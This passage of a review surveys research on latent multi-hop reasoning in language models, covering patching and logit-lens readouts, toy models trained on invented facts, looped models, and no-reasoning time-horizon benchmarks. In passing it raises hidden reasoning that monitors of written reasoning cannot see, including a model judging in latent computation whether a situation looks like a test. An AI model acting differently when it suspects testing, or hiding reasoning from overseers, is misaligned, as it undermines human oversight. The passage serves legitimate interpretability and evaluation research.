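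They also made replacements of the same size in random directions. From the second loop on, these produced the donor's answer 67 to 82 percentage points less often. In the first loop, however, random replacements succeeded 51% of the time, so the result there is less specific to the entity.

Another control used donors that had reached the same entity through different relations. These insertions preserved the original answer in more than 99.5% of cases from the second loop onwards, so inserting part of another run's vector did not in itself disrupt the model. The later steps evidently depended on which entity the model had reached and very little on the relations used to reach it.

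The timing also fits a serial process. After a replacement in any of the first four loops, the new answer almost never appeared before the fifth loop, but the next two entities in the chain changed within one loop in 81% to 98% of cases. The edit therefore changed the final answer through the intermediate entities rather than directly. This model, with a vocabulary of 217 tokens, is very different from Claude, but the same controls would work on larger models.

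For a natural question, combining the edit with a readout also helps. If inserting "Michael Jackson" at ordinary strength changes the answer, and a readout shows "Stevie Wonder" at the same position and strength in the normal run, then the layers that responded to "Michael Jackson" probably respond to "Stevie Wonder" in the normal run. If the readout shows no singer in the normal run, the edit may have created a second hop that the model doesn't otherwise make.

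### When another route takes over

When one component of a network stops working, others may also supply the missing information, a form of self-repair that McGrath and colleagues named the hydra effect in 2023. Suppose a model can reach "Lula" either through the singer or directly from the song. Removing the model's representation of the singer would leave the answer unchanged, and a researcher might wrongly conclude that the model never used it.

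*Bridge Routing Heads* (2026) identifies attention heads that help carry the bridge entity in models including Llama 3.1 70B, and replaces their outputs with averages. This increased the surprisal of the right answer by 0.84 to 2.07, which is equivalent to cutting its probability to 13–43% of its previous value if the logarithms are natural. These figures compare the altered model with an intact one, so they include any harm from disabling heads in general. A smaller set of heads, specific to each language, did more damage than randomly chosen heads in every model and language tested.

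Strengthening a route avoids the problem of compensation. When *Bridge Routing Heads* amplified the language-specific heads on questions the models had got wrong, accuracy rose steadily as amplification increased. For Korean questions in Llama 3.1 70B, it rose from 2% at the weakest setting to 6% at the strongest. The heads therefore affect the answer, but amplifying them left most of the failures uncorrected.

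Compensation is also less of a problem for a swap than for a removal. A backup route that starts from the song might hide the effect of changing the singer by restoring "Lula", but it could not produce "Katherine". A specific new answer is therefore strong evidence that the model can use the singer. If the answer doesn't change, that is much weaker evidence that the model doesn't use the singer.

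### Measuring a mixture of routes

Serial and direct routes can contribute to the same answer, as the graph for Dallas suggests. Whether the top answer changes then depends on which route is stronger. The size of the change gives more information. Suppose the serial route adds s bits to the log-odds of "Lula" over "Katherine", and the direct route adds d. Replacing the singer reverses the serial contribution and leaves the direct one alone:

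normal log-odds = d + s

log-odds after the swap = d − s

So s is half the difference between the two measurements, and d is half their sum. If the odds of "Lula" over "Katherine" fall from 256:1 (8 bits) to 4:1 (2 bits), then s is 3 and d is 5. The model still answers "Lula", but the serial route supplied three of the original eight bits. If the odds instead fall to 1:16 (−4 bits), then s is 6 and d is 2. The answer changes to "Katherine", although the direct route supplied two of the original eight bits in favor of "Lula".

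This calculation assumes that the routes add up without affecting each other and that the model knows both mothers equally well. Self-repair would violate the first assumption, and differences in fame would often violate the second. Researchers can reduce the second problem by swapping the singers in both directions and averaging the results. They can check the first by replacing the singer's representation only partway. If the routes add, replacing half of it should shift the log-odds half as much as replacing all of it.

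## Models trained on tasks whose steps are known

For a question like the one about "Superstition", nobody knows how much the model relied on identifying the singer to reach its answer, so researchers have nothing to check a readout against. If they instead train a model on made-up facts, they know the bridge entity in every question and whether the two ends of a chain ever appeared together in the training data. A readout that can't recover the steps under these conditions is unlikely to do better in a model trained on the internet.

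A model trained on invented facts may still memorise the answers, or find an unforeseen way to skip the intermediate answer. Most of these studies therefore alter the network's vectors as well as reading them, to test which method the model learned.

### Two hops after very long training

In *Grokked Transformers are Implicit Reasoners*, Wang, Yue and colleagues (2024) trained an eight-layer transformer from scratch on an invented world of 2,000 entities, each with 20 random facts. Every entity and relation was a single token, so a two-hop question was three tokens long: a starting entity, a first relation and a second relation. The training data contained every individual fact and many of the possible two-hop questions. They then tested the model on two-hop questions that were not in the training data.

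After about 14,000 training steps, the model had memorised its training data with over 99% accuracy, but it had never answered more than 9.2% of the new two-hop questions correctly. Wang and colleagues kept training it for about 50 times as long, and its accuracy on the new questions rose to nearly 100%. Such delayed generalisation is called grokking. The result showed that a transformer could learn to combine two facts, while the largest language models in 2024 often failed to combine facts they had learned.

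The logit lens and activation patching located the two hops. By layer 5, the bridge entity was readable at the first relation's token, and later layers combined it with the second relation to reach the answer. But the bridge was already strongly readable there when the model had only just memorised its training data, and replacing the vector at that stage had little effect on the answer. The effect grew as the model learned to generalise. The lens therefore found the same bridge at the same layer both when the model mostly recalled its answers directly and later, when it took two steps.

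*Why Knowing Both Hops Is Not Enough* reports the same stability in a similar model. The layer where the bridge entity formed changed only early in memorisation.

Some questions need two facts, neither of which depends on the other. When asked to compare two entities, for instance by age, the model looked up both values in parallel in the lower layers and compared them in the upper layers.

### Why two known facts may not combine

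Wang and colleagues held back 5% of the facts, which appeared in training on their own but never as part of a two-hop question. The model never learned to chain these facts, even after 2 million training steps, although it could use them to compare entities. Both lookups in a comparison happen in the same layers, but the second lookup in a chain happens above layer 5, so the model needs another copy of the fact in those higher layers. Training encourages storing that copy only for facts that have served as second hops.

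*Why Knowing Both Hops Is Not Enough* separated the two hops by holding back one fact at a time:

| First fact | Second fact | Result on new questions |
|---|---|---|
| Seen in two-hop questions | Seen in two-hop questions | Succeeds |
| Seen only alone | Seen in two-hop questions | Succeeds, later in training |
| Seen in two-hop questions | Seen only alone | Fails |
| Seen only alone | Seen only alone | Fails |

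When the model answers a one-hop question, the answer is already present by layer 5, and the upper layers only convert it into an output. A single matrix could predict the final vector from the layer 5 vector almost perfectly for one-hop questions, but much less well for two-hop ones. So if a fact appeared in training only on its own, the upper layers never had to retrieve it.

The researchers tested this explanation by training the upper layers further on the held-back facts, presented as hidden vectors instead of tokens. Accuracy improved substantially on the questions the model had been getting wrong. They also tried a looped version in which four layers ran twice, so that the same weights handled both hops. It answered 97% of questions correctly when only the second fact was held back, and 84% when both were. On natural-language questions built from a public database, the figures were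 79% and 66%.

Wang and colleagues confirmed that layer 5 encoded the bridge entity even for held-back facts, where accuracy was zero, so reading out the bridge would not have revealed the problem. Biran and colleagues saw a similar pattern in pretrained models, where the bridge was readable almost as often when the model failed as when it succeeded.

In *Lessons from Studying Two-Hop Latent Reasoning*, Balesni, Korbak and Evans (2024) fine-tuned pretrained models, including Llama 3 8B and GPT-4o, on invented facts. One document might state that Russ is married to Hay, and another that Hay was born in a city called Showing. The researchers also trained the models on the two-hop question, such as where Russ's spouse was born, for 450 of these chains and tested them on 243 others. The models could recall the individual facts and usually combine them when they wrote out their reasoning, but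 they did no better than chance when they answered without it.

The models may have failed because they stored the facts in the wrong order of layers. But if that were the only problem, about half the chains should have been in the right order by luck. The researchers also trained the first facts into Llama's lower layers and the second facts into the layers above, and accuracy stayed at chance. Then they rewarded the model for making the bridge entity readable by the logit lens at layer 10. It learned to do this for the training questions but not for new ones. On the training questions, the lens would have found nearly every bridge entity even though the model had not learned to make the hop.

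The models did better when both facts appeared in the same document or in the prompt, and when the second fact was real. After learning that the fictional Nadia Hassan-Virtanen's favourite programming language is Scala, Llama sometimes correctly answered who created her favourite language. Across 17 sets of such facts, it correctly answered over 99% of questions about the invented first hop, about 65% of those about the real second hop, and about 20% of the two-hop questions. If it had always combined the facts it could recall, it would have answered about 64% of the two-hop questions (0.99 × 0.65), so its actual accuracy was roughly a third of that.

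No document linked Nadia to the creator of Scala, so these answers are strong evidence of hidden two-step reasoning in a pretrained model, and that evidence doesn't depend on a readout. Balesni and colleagues leave open why a real second fact helps. One guess is that a fact about Scala appears in so many contexts in ordinary text that the upper layers acquire a usable copy of it, while a few invented sentences aren't enough to produce one.

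### Chains of up to four hops

Yao, Du and colleagues (2025), in *Language models can learn implicit multi-hop reasoning*, trained 12-layer models from scratch on longer questions, such as "Who is the instructor of the teacher of Jennifer?" Their larger dataset had 500 people in five tiers, and 20 relations linked each person to people in the tier above. The table shows the smallest amount of training data they tried that gave at least 80% accuracy on new questions:

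| Hops | Possible questions | Training questions needed | Share of possible questions |
|---|---|---|---|
| 2 | 40,000 | 20,000 | 50% |
| 3 | 800,000 | 200,000 | 25% |
| 4 | 16,000,000 | 2,000,000 | 12.5% |

Each extra hop multiplied the number of possible questions by 20 and the data needed by 10. The data needed grew mainly because there were more combinations of relations. When the researchers allowed only one relation for each of the first two hops, the model learned four-hop questions from the original 20,000. Teaching shorter chains first also cut the data needed for four hops from 2 million to 100,000. Ordinary text probably contains few four-hop questions, so a pretrained model may not have had enough practice to learn a general method for them, though its practice with shorter chains should help.

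To find the steps in the four-hop model, Yao and colleagues trained linear probes at every layer and token. Only the last token before the answer encoded all the entities in the chain. They then patched that token, replacing its vector with one from a question whose chain differed in a single entity. Changing the first entity had the strongest effect in layer 1, changing the second mainly in layers 2 and 3, and changing later entities in higher layers. The layer method recovered the known steps in the right order, and patching confirmed that they mattered.

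The number of layers the models needed also fits one hop at a time. In a preliminary experiment on the smaller dataset, with enough training data for a 12-layer model to succeed, accuracy depended on depth as follows:

| | 2 layers | 3 layers | 4 layers | 5 layers |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 2 hops | 31% | 96% | 97% | 100% |
| 3 hops | 13% | 55% | 100% | 100% |
| 4 hops | 25% | 38% | 83% | 95% |

In each row, the model needed one more layer than the number of hops to reach 95%.

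Yao and colleagues offer a proof that depth must grow this way. In their questions the relations come before the person's name, so information about the relations has to reach the last few tokens through attention. In a model with L layers, H attention heads per layer and vectors of d numbers with p bits each, at most 4LHdp bits can get through. In the worst case, those bits have to distinguish at least 1.5ᵏ different combinations of k relations, which takes more than k/2 bits. Hence

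L ≥ k / (8pdH)

The proof assumes that the pattern of attention doesn't depend on whom the question is about. Even if that assumption holds, the bound is too weak to explain the table. For the paper's own model, with 12 heads, vectors of 768 numbers and an assumed 16-bit precision, the right-hand side is k / 1,179,648. The bound would require a second layer only for chains of more than a million hops, and the theorem covers only chains with fewer hops than there are entities. The extra layer per hop therefore reflects what these models learned, and a different model might learn to combine hops.

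### Arithmetic that depends on a fixed pattern

Lin, Xie and colleagues (2025), in *Implicit Reasoning in Transformers is Reasoning through Shortcuts*, trained a 12-layer model on chains of additions and subtractions, such as

a = 6 + 2, b = a − 3, c = 4 + b

When every problem listed its equations in order, the model solved all new problems of up to five steps, 99% of those with six and nearly 90% of those with seven, although it had never trained on more than five. Patching showed that the effect of the first number moved from one equation to the next, reaching a slightly higher layer each time. When the researchers changed the numbers in the first two equations but kept the result of the second the same, the effect of the change faded from the third equation on, so the later steps used that result and not the numbers that produced it.

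Lin and colleagues then trained a model on equations in shuffled order. Its accuracy on five-step problems fell to about 40%, mostly because it failed when equations subtracted a variable. On problems with the equations in order, it got 92% right when no equation subtracted a variable, 20% when one did and 3% to 5% when more did. They infer that the model had learned to ignore the variables and add up the signed numbers, here 6 + 2 − 3 + 4 = 9. This shortcut fails if the second equation is b = 3 − a, because the 6 and the 2 must then be subtracted.

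Layer readouts could easily fail to show this difference. If a model adds the signed numbers from left to right, its running totals are 8, 5 and 9, which are also the values of a, b and c. Finding those values in order would not show whether the model had tracked the variables. Only problems where the shortcut fails can distinguish the two methods.

Several large models from 2024 had the same weakness when they had to answer without writing out their steps. On three-step problems, GPT-4o's accuracy fell from nearly 100% to about 30% when two equations subtracted a variable. Lin and colleagues conclude that large models also rely on shortcuts. GPT-4o did better on nine-step problems without subtracted variables than on these three-step ones, which is hard to explain if it was working through the steps in turn, even if minus signs are harder for any method to handle. Later and larger models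 may differ. Brauer and colleagues gave DeepSeek V3 chains that involved multiplying the variables, so it could not have solved them by adding signed numbers.

### Hidden vectors in place of written steps

CODI is a training method that teaches a model to replace its written steps with a fixed number of hidden vectors. The same model learns both to write out the steps and to produce the vectors instead, and training pulls its internal state just before the answer towards the same values in both cases. *Do Latent-CoT Models Think Step-by-Step?* (2026) examines a three-layer CODI model with six hidden vectors on a task where each value depends on the one before:

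s₁ = x₁, sₜ = sₜ₋₁ × xₜ + 1 (mod 50)

Here "mod 50" means keeping the remainder after division by 50. The inputs 6, 9 and 4 give 6, then 5 (because 55 leaves a remainder of 5), then 21.

On two-hop problems like this one, the logit lens recovered the middle value from all six hidden vectors. The researchers then swapped in vectors from problems with the same last input but a different middle value. Replacing the first vector changed the answer to the other problem's answer in 80% of cases, and replacing the second did so in 72%. The rate was 0.5% for the fifth and zero for the sixth. The logit lens alone would have made the middle value seem equally important in all six vectors.

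The later copies still held usable information. When the researchers let the answer position read only the sixth hidden vector, the model got 28% right, compared with 4% when it could read none of the vectors and 80% when it could read only the fourth. The model could evidently draw on several copies, and replacing a late one left the earlier ones intact. Swapping a value at a single position can therefore understate how much the model depends on that value. Self-repair causes a similar problem.

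With three hops, most training runs showed both intermediate values in order. With four or more, only the last one or two were readable, even in chains of 31 hops. The researchers attribute this to the task destroying information, which makes earlier steps matter less to the answer, so the model can rely mostly on the last few. For example, with a modulus of 50, multiplying by 10 reduces the 50 possible values to five, and 29 of the 49 possible multipliers lose some information. With a prime modulus such as 41, no multiplier loses any. Accuracy dropped sharply in that case, and even the last intermediate value was no longer readable. A second task, in which the researchers directly controlled how much information each step destroyed, showed the same pattern.

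This explains why the model could do without a full chain, but the missing values still mattered. Most of the 29 multipliers merge values only in pairs, and patching showed that earlier inputs still affected the answer through the hidden vectors, though generally less the further back they were. The hidden vectors must have kept some information about the early steps in a form that neither the lens nor the probes could turn into a value.

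### Reading a looped model

An ordinary layer has one place in the sequence of computation. A layer in a loop has one for every pass, so researchers have to record both the layer and the pass in which a result appears. For a model that consists only of the loop,

depth = (pass − 1) × number of layers in the loop + layer

In a loop of four layers, layer 2 on the fifth pass has a depth of 18. Depth determines which results can depend on which, but it doesn't show that layer 2 has the same weights on every pass. A readout that works at one layer may fail at the next layer, then work again at the original layer one pass later. The same difficulty would arise in GPT-6 Astra if it is looped.

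Sesodia, Sock and colleagues (2026), in *Inside the Loop*, compared an ordinary 32-layer model with one that runs the same four layers eight times. Each prompt listed the links of a 16-node cycle in shuffled order and asked which node lies a given number of hops from a starting node. The researchers counted a node as readable when a linear probe was at least 50 percentage points more accurate than a control probe trained on shuffled labels.

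On four-hop questions, the looped model's intermediate nodes became readable a few layers apart, and the answer was readable by a depth of 16. In the ordinary model, all three intermediate nodes and the answer first became readable between layers 26 and 30. The ordinary model learned the task reliably only at a slower learning rate. Both models had the same total depth and solved the same problems, but the looped model seemed to take about four layers per hop and the ordinary model about one. The spacing between results is therefore a poor guide to how many steps a computation contains.

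The number of hops per pass varies. On eight-hop questions, a model with 16 passes usually took about one hop per pass, while a model with four passes took several. In one training run of the 16-pass model, hops 2 to 7 never became readable, although the model reached the right answer. The logit lens missed more hops than the probes did. For each number of passes, it showed every hop in only one training run.

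To check that the model used these nodes, Sesodia and colleagues replaced its vectors with ones from a prompt with the same cycle but a different starting node. In two of three runs, the model always finished the other prompt's walk if they replaced the vectors after the second pass or later. But a whole vector can also carry the starting node and the number of hops, not just the current node. In a stricter test, they used a vector from a prompt with a different cycle. If the vector held only the current node, the model should have continued from that node along the original prompt's cycle. It did so in only one of five runs. The probes recovered the right sequence in most runs, but the evidence that the model worked from those nodes alone is much weaker.

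Huginn-3.5B is a looped model trained for general use. It has two layers before the loop, four inside it and two after it, so 16 passes give a total depth of 2 + 4 × 16 + 2 = 68. In *Latent Chain-of-Thought?*, Lu, Yang and colleagues (2025) gave it sums such as 2 × 3 + 1 and analysed 67 that it answered correctly without writing any steps. If the model worked in steps, the intermediate result, 6, should have risen in rank before the final answer, 7. Instead, both rose together within the first few passes, and the final answer ranked higher. At around the sixth pass, the intermediate result overtook the final answer for most sums, which Lu and colleagues could not explain.

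Which readout returned digits also depended on the layer. At the fourth layer of the loop, the logit lens returned words such as "unity" and "friendships", while a second readout, which passes the same vector through the model's last two layers before the output step, returned digits. At the first layer, the logit lens returned digits and the second readout returned words such as "answer". *A Mechanistic Analysis of Looped Reasoning Language Models* (2026) suggests a reason. In many looped models, each layer's output settles towards its own fixed vector, so the network goes through the same cycle of states on every pass. A readout fitted to one point in the cycle may therefore fail at all the others.

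Lu and colleagues call their evidence limited, and it doesn't rule out hidden steps. Their baseline was the word "the", which can become unlikely as soon as the model predicts that a number comes next. Both the 6 and the 7 could rise for that reason alone, so a wrong digit would have been a better comparison. Their main analysis also followed only one layer per pass, so two hops within a single pass would look simultaneous. Sesodia and colleagues add that Huginn was trained with a varying number of passes, which may have made it less likely to learn to do particular steps in particular passes.

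Huginn's looped computation did not replace written reasoning. On grade-school maths problems, its accuracy never exceeded 5% without written steps, even with 256 passes through the loop, compared with at least 25% when it wrote them out.

### From small trained models to pretrained ones

The layer method recovered the known steps most reliably when a model had a single dominant way of solving its task. Yao and colleagues' four-hop model had trained on 2 million questions of the same form, and Lin and colleagues' more successful model had trained only on equations presented in order. Both solved nearly every new problem of the lengths they had trained on, so an average over problems described most individual problems. Each intermediate answer was a single token with a known value. Pretrained models seldom meet these conditions. They learn from text that presents facts in many orders, and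 Khandelwal and Pavlick found clear traces of intermediate answers in one such model on some tasks and none on others. Intermediate answers are more likely to appear in order across the layers for short arithmetic, which a model has seen often in training, than for a four-hop question about a singer.

In the small models, a readable bridge entity meant little until the model could answer combinations missing from its training data. Researchers also can't usually run this check on a pretrained model, because they can rarely establish that a real question is new to it. Balesni and colleagues' half-invented chains are an exception. Apart from lucky guesses, a correct answer about the creator of Nadia's favourite language has to go through Scala. Balesni and colleagues did not apply a layer readout to these questions. If someone did, the share of correct answers in which the readout failed to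 find "Scala" would measure how often it misses a step that took place. The share of wrong answers in which it found "Scala" would measure how often a model identifies the bridge entity without completing the second hop.

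## What models can answer without writing any reasoning

Balesni and colleagues' test with half-invented chains gave good evidence of hidden reasoning without a readout, because it relied only on the model's answers. Researchers can run the same kind of test on closed models such as GPT-6 Astra, whose layers outsiders can't inspect. If a model immediately gives a correct answer that it could not have memorised or guessed, it must have computed that answer before writing anything.

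However, a correct answer doesn't show how the model reached it. A model that names Lula may have identified Stevie Wonder first, or it may have combined several associations in parallel. A model that answers wrongly may still have identified the singer and then failed on the second hop. Readouts and edits can separate these cases, but they require access to the network and often cover only a few hundred questions. Accuracy tests can cover thousands of questions and dozens of models, so they are better for measuring how much models can do without writing any reasoning.

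### Questions designed to exclude shortcuts

Yang, Kassner and colleagues looked for pairs of facts that are each well known but rarely appear together. They favoured pairs with many possible bridge entities and many possible answers, which makes guessing harder. They left out questions where the name of the first entity suggests the bridge, as "University of Washington" suggests the United States. They also left out questions with a more direct link between the two ends. For example, the answer to a question about which country hosted the Olympics in Scarlett Johansson's birth year is the United States, where Johansson was also born. About 100,000 questions passed these rules, and 7,232 remained after the researchers searched for documents that mention both ends of the chain and removed the questions with a match.

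The researchers then screened the questions separately for each of 41 models. They removed guessable questions with Biran and colleagues' method of leaving out part of the prompt. They also dropped a question if the model listed several candidates or wrote the bridge entity before the answer, as in "1984, United States". For the remaining questions they calculated

latent composability = two-hop questions answered correctly / questions where the model knows both facts separately

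The two best models did very well when the bridge entity was a country and very badly when it was a year:

| Bridge entity | Questions in the test | Claude 3.5 Sonnet | GPT-4o |
|---|---|---|---|
| Country | 166 | 82.6% | 84.5% |
| Year | 6,975 | 6.7% | 5.7% |
| All types | 7,232 | 8.4% | 7.6% |

The overall scores mostly reflect the year questions, which make up 96% of the test. If country and year questions counted equally, Claude would score about 45% instead of 8.4%, so how well these models combined two facts depended on the type of question. When GPT-4o wrote out its reasoning, it correctly answered 92.8% of the two-hop questions for which it could recall both facts. It usually failed to combine them without writing.

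Yang and colleagues suspect that models do better with countries because their training text more often presents facts about a country together. This would fit the finding, from models trained on invented facts, that a model can use a fact as a second hop only if the fact served as one in training. Some of these questions may also barely need a first hop, since 138 of the 166 country questions start from a university, and a model may recall a university's country almost as readily as the meaning of a word.

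In Mistral 7B, a Patchscopes readout recovered the bridge entity more often for country questions than for year questions, even though the model had learned both facts in every case. This matches the accuracy scores and suggests that the weakness on years probably begins with the first hop, at least in that model.

On a similar set of questions without this filtering, the average score was about three times as high. However, the search covered public collections of text rather than each model's actual training data. For one model, OLMo 7B, the researchers had all the training data in order and could confirm that the two ends of a chain had never appeared together in a training sequence. At some point in training, OLMo could recall both facts for 110 suitable questions, and at some point it answered 13 of the two-hop questions correctly. In 12 of those 13 cases, it learned the separate facts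 before it began to combine them. We would expect this order if OLMo composed the facts, but 12 cases is a small sample.

### Longer chains in newer models

Newer models do better, even on longer chains. One set of questions uses a number from one fact to select the next, as in "Who won the Nobel Prize in Chemistry in (1900 + the atomic number of technetium)?" Always giving the most common answer would succeed less than 5% of the time. When the models had to answer immediately, they scored as follows:

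| Model | Two hops | Three hops |
|---|---|---|
| GPT-4 | 9.7% | 3.9% |
| Claude Opus 4 | 31% | 7% |
| Gemini 3 Pro | 60% | 34% |

On four-hop questions, every model scored at or near chance. Gemini's three-hop score is close to the square of its two-hop score (0.6 × 0.6 = 36%), as if it had a 60% chance of making each additional hop. At that rate, it would have answered about 22% of the four-hop questions. It may have run out of layers for the last hop, but the longer questions also combine different kinds of facts, which could explain the drop instead.

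The scores for Gemini and Opus come from prompts that listed the numbers from 1 to 300 after the question. Without this filler, Gemini's scores fell to 46% on two hops and 18% on three. Repeating the question helped about as much as filler. An easier task was to add two recalled numbers, such as an element's atomic number and someone's age at death. On this task, with no worked examples in the prompt, five repetitions of the question raised Claude Opus 4.5's accuracy from 65% to 85%.

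Filler and repetition give the model more token positions at which to compute in parallel, but they don't lengthen the longest chain of dependent steps, because neither lets a result from a high layer return to a low one. Repetition also lets each word's vector in the second copy draw on the whole question. In the second copy of the question about "Superstition", for example, the vector at "mother" can hold information about the song, because the title has already appeared in the first copy. A readout applied only to the first copy could therefore miss part of the computation.

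### Measuring hidden reasoning in human time

Three-hop questions, chess puzzles and programming tasks are hard to compare by counting steps. Ward, Gould and Woodruff, in *Estimating No-CoT Task-Completion Time Horizons of Frontier AI Models*, compare such tasks by how long they take people. A model's no-CoT time horizon is how long a task takes people when the model has a 50% chance of completing it without writing any reasoning. The researchers extended earlier work by Ryan Greenblatt and tested 14 models, from GPT-2 to GPT-5.5, on 43 sets of tasks, including mathematics, coding, general knowledge and tool use.

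They had measured human completion times for some tasks and ran small trials to get times for others. They asked Claude Opus 4.7 to estimate the rest, using the known times as examples. As a second measure of difficulty, they ran OpenAI's o3-mini on each question eight times with written reasoning and took the smallest number of reasoning tokens among its correct attempts.

They then fitted a curve for each model that relates success to the logarithm of human time. It has the form

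log-odds of success = −s × ln(t / h)

where t is the human time, h is the 50% horizon and s determines how quickly success falls as tasks get longer. When t equals h, the log-odds are zero and the model succeeds half the time.

GPT-5.5's time horizon h was about 3 minutes (95% interval 0.84 to 62 minutes), or about 1,500 tokens of o3-mini's reasoning. Across models, the time horizon doubled every 373 days, with an interval of 167 to 691 days, which means growth by a factor of about 1.4 to 4.5 per year. The token horizon doubled every 437 days, with a narrower interval of 341 to 571 days that leaves out uncertainty in the token counts themselves.

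The evaluation organisation METR found a doubling time of 182 days for software tasks that models do with written reasoning. Ward and colleagues say the two trends diverged after GPT-4 because most of the gains since then came from written reasoning. They think three minutes is enough for some single decisions, such as whether a situation looks like a test, but probably too short for complex long-term planning.

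Three minutes of human time doesn't correspond to a fixed number of hidden steps. A person may spend most of that time reading or doing separate sums that a transformer could do in parallel. Some of the tasks also test recall, as the researchers acknowledge, and a model that remembers an obscure fact can do in one lookup what would take a person minutes. Time horizons are useful for tracking how much models can do without writing any reasoning, but they can't be converted into layers or hops.

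### GPT-6 Astra

GPT-6 Astra, which may be looped, did so well on these tasks that its horizon is hard to estimate. *Estimating GPT-6 Astra's no-CoT Time Horizon* gives results for 37 of the 43 sets. Astra scored at least 98% on ten of them, compared with four for GPT-5.5. For the 31 sets with short answers, Astra's fitted horizon was 2.5 hours, with a 95% interval that began at 13 minutes and had no meaningful upper limit. There were too few long tasks to show where its success would drop.

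The analysis made up for the missing tasks by adding ten imaginary sets of tasks that take people between 2 and 96 hours, and assuming that Astra would fail all of them. This lowered the estimate to 18.7 minutes, with an interval of 8 minutes to 1 hour. The post concludes that the horizon is probably between 15 and 40 minutes.

That judgement depends heavily on the imaginary tasks. When the shortest of them took two hours, adding one set gave a median estimate of 1.1 hours, three sets gave 39 minutes, ten gave 21 minutes and twenty gave 16 minutes. One reader objected that if the fitted curve is right, Astra should not score zero on the long tasks, so the assumption that it does needs other evidence. The reply was that Astra already does badly on some much shorter puzzles and would surely fail longer versions of them. This is a reasonable argument for a horizon below several hours, but we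 can't tell from it whether 15 or 40 minutes is closer.

Two other sources support this. According to the post, Britain's AI Security Institute estimated a no-CoT horizon of 30 minutes from mathematics alone. OpenAI's *GPT-6 Astra System Card* (2026) reports that the Institute's tests suggest the horizon may have grown about tenfold. Ward and colleagues' median forecast had been about 7 minutes by 2028 and 25 minutes by 2030.

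The fitted curve is shallow (s = 0.554), so the 19-minute estimate doesn't mean that Astra can do everything a person does in that time. The curve implies that Astra succeeds on 80% of tasks that take a person a minute and a half and 22% of those that take three hours. Separate horizons for different kinds of task ranged from 15 seconds for KenKen, a number puzzle, to 2.6 hours for detecting sabotage from an AI agent's actions.

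Because the intervals for the two models overlap, a comparison on the same tasks is more informative. Astra did at least as well as GPT-5.5 on 33 of the 37 sets, with an average gain of 19.5 percentage points. Some of the largest gains were on tasks that seem to need several dependent steps, but it improved much less on some puzzles:

| Task | GPT-5.5 | GPT-6 Astra |
|---|---|---|
| N-hop lookup | 63% | 100% |
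| Causal reasoning | 44% | 100% |
| ARC-AGI-1, abstract pattern puzzles | 28% | 92% |
| ARC-AGI-2, a harder version | 1% | 55% |
| Competition mathematics | 39% | 77% |
| Sudoku | 25% | 31% |
| KenKen | 3% | 15% |

Part of the gain could come from the testing conditions. Astra received a different instruction, written to discourage reasoning, and had one attempt at each question instead of eight.

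Astra never failed the lookup task, which had up to ten hops, but it may not have taken ten steps in sequence. If the prompt contains all the links, as "lookup" suggests, a model could cover ten hops in four rounds with the doubling method.

Hand-written questions better show what Astra can do with facts it has to recall. On each of 24 prompts, with 540 samples per model in total, Astra was at least as accurate as OpenAI's earlier GPT-5.6 Sol. When asked for the best-known physicist whose first name starts with the same three letters as the grain in sake, Astra was right in all 20 samples and Sol in none.

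A second comparison makes the same question longer one hop at a time. In the shortest version, the model has to identify the inventor whose name Belgrade's international airport bears, count the letters in that surname, and give the element with that atomic number. The longer versions describe Belgrade instead of naming it:

| Starting point | GPT-6 Astra | GPT-5.6 Sol |
|---|---|---|
| Belgrade | 100% | 30% |
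| The farthest-downstream national capital on the Danube | 70% | 0% |
| The same, with the Danube described as the longest river through Ulm | 62% | 4% |
| The same, with Ulm described as Einstein's birth city | 20% | 0% |

Every version of the question has the same answer, so an unfamiliar answer can't explain why Astra did worse as the chain grew. If Astra had recognised the end of the question and ignored the beginning, its accuracy should have stayed about the same. The decline suggests that it had to work out the earlier links, although the longer wording may also have made the question harder. Astra was given a single question, with 20 or 50 attempts at each wording, so the figures measure how reliably it answers that question rather than how well it handles long chains in general.

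### Memorised answers, guesses and unseen reasoning

A model can score well without hidden reasoning if its training data contained the test questions. Ward and colleagues keep their datasets private to reduce this risk, and many of the prompts about the physicist and the airport were written specifically for the comparison. Using new questions doesn't rule out every shortcut, because a new question can still contain a familiar combination of facts.

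Another approach is to change a familiar question and see whether the model still gives the old answer. In *Large Reasoning Models Are (Not Yet) Multilingual Latent Reasoners*, Liu, Zhao and colleagues (2026) did this with grade-school maths problems in 11 languages. They used three models, with 7, 14 and 32 billion parameters, that had learned to reason from DeepSeek-R1's outputs. For each model, they took problems it had solved without writing any reasoning and changed one number in each problem.

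On the English problems, the models repeated the original answer in 27% to 32% of cases. These figures overstate memorisation, because the models had ten attempts and about 10% of the edits left the correct answer unchanged. The largest model also repeated the original answer in 20% of cases when it could write out its reasoning, so only 12 of its 32 percentage points were specific to answering immediately.

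The researchers conclude that the models mostly recomputed the answers. The evidence is weaker than it might seem, because the figures show how often the models gave the old answer, not how often they got the new one right, so a model that gave a random number would also pass. In a second test, the researchers reworded the problems but kept the numbers, and the largest model solved 81% of the English ones without writing any reasoning. That rules out dependence on the exact wording, but a model could still recognise a familiar problem from its numbers.

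A model is more likely to guess correctly when there are few possible answers. Most surnames have between four and nine letters, for example, so a model that ignored the airport could pick one of the six corresponding elements and be right about one time in six. Sol's 30% on the shortest version (6 out of 20) is therefore weak evidence that it followed the chain. Astra's 100% is much harder to explain by guessing.

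Finally, a closed model might reason in tokens that the user never sees. Gemini 3 Pro had no setting to turn reasoning off, so the multi-hop test counted a response as wrong if any reasoning came back with it. If the interface sometimes failed to return the reasoning, Gemini's score would be too high. For Astra, OpenAI's interface reported zero reasoning tokens, but outsiders can't verify that count.

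The pattern of failures suggests that the counts are right. Gemini was near chance on four-hop questions, and Astra solved only 15% of the KenKen puzzles. Models that were writing out hidden reasoning should have done much better. OpenAI, which controls Astra directly, also prevented it from reasoning and found that it could do far more than earlier models, including on tasks that require an immediate number. OpenAI has no plans to let customers turn reasoning off.

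### Answers that form before the written reasoning ends

Even when a model writes out its reasoning, it may have reached some results before writing them. Kudo, Aoki and colleagues (2024), in *Think-to-Talk or Talk-to-Think?*, looked for such results in problems like "A = 1 + B, B = 2 + 3, A = ?". They trained linear probes for every layer and token position to predict the value of each variable, and tested them on 2,000 new problems. The table shows the best accuracy in Qwen2.5-7B before the model began to write:

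| Steps needed to find the value | Best probe accuracy before writing |
|---|---|
| 1 | 99–100% |
| 2 | 46–55% |
| 3 | 25% |

Once the model was writing, the probes recovered every value it needed with 100% accuracy. The researchers conclude that the model does single steps in advance and longer calculations as it writes. The boundary may be less sharp, because 50% is far above chance when there are ten possible digits. The model may have worked out some two-step values early, or the visible numbers may have made some digits more likely than others. The model also computed values that the question didn't need, so a value the probes can recover isn't necessarily a step towards the answer.

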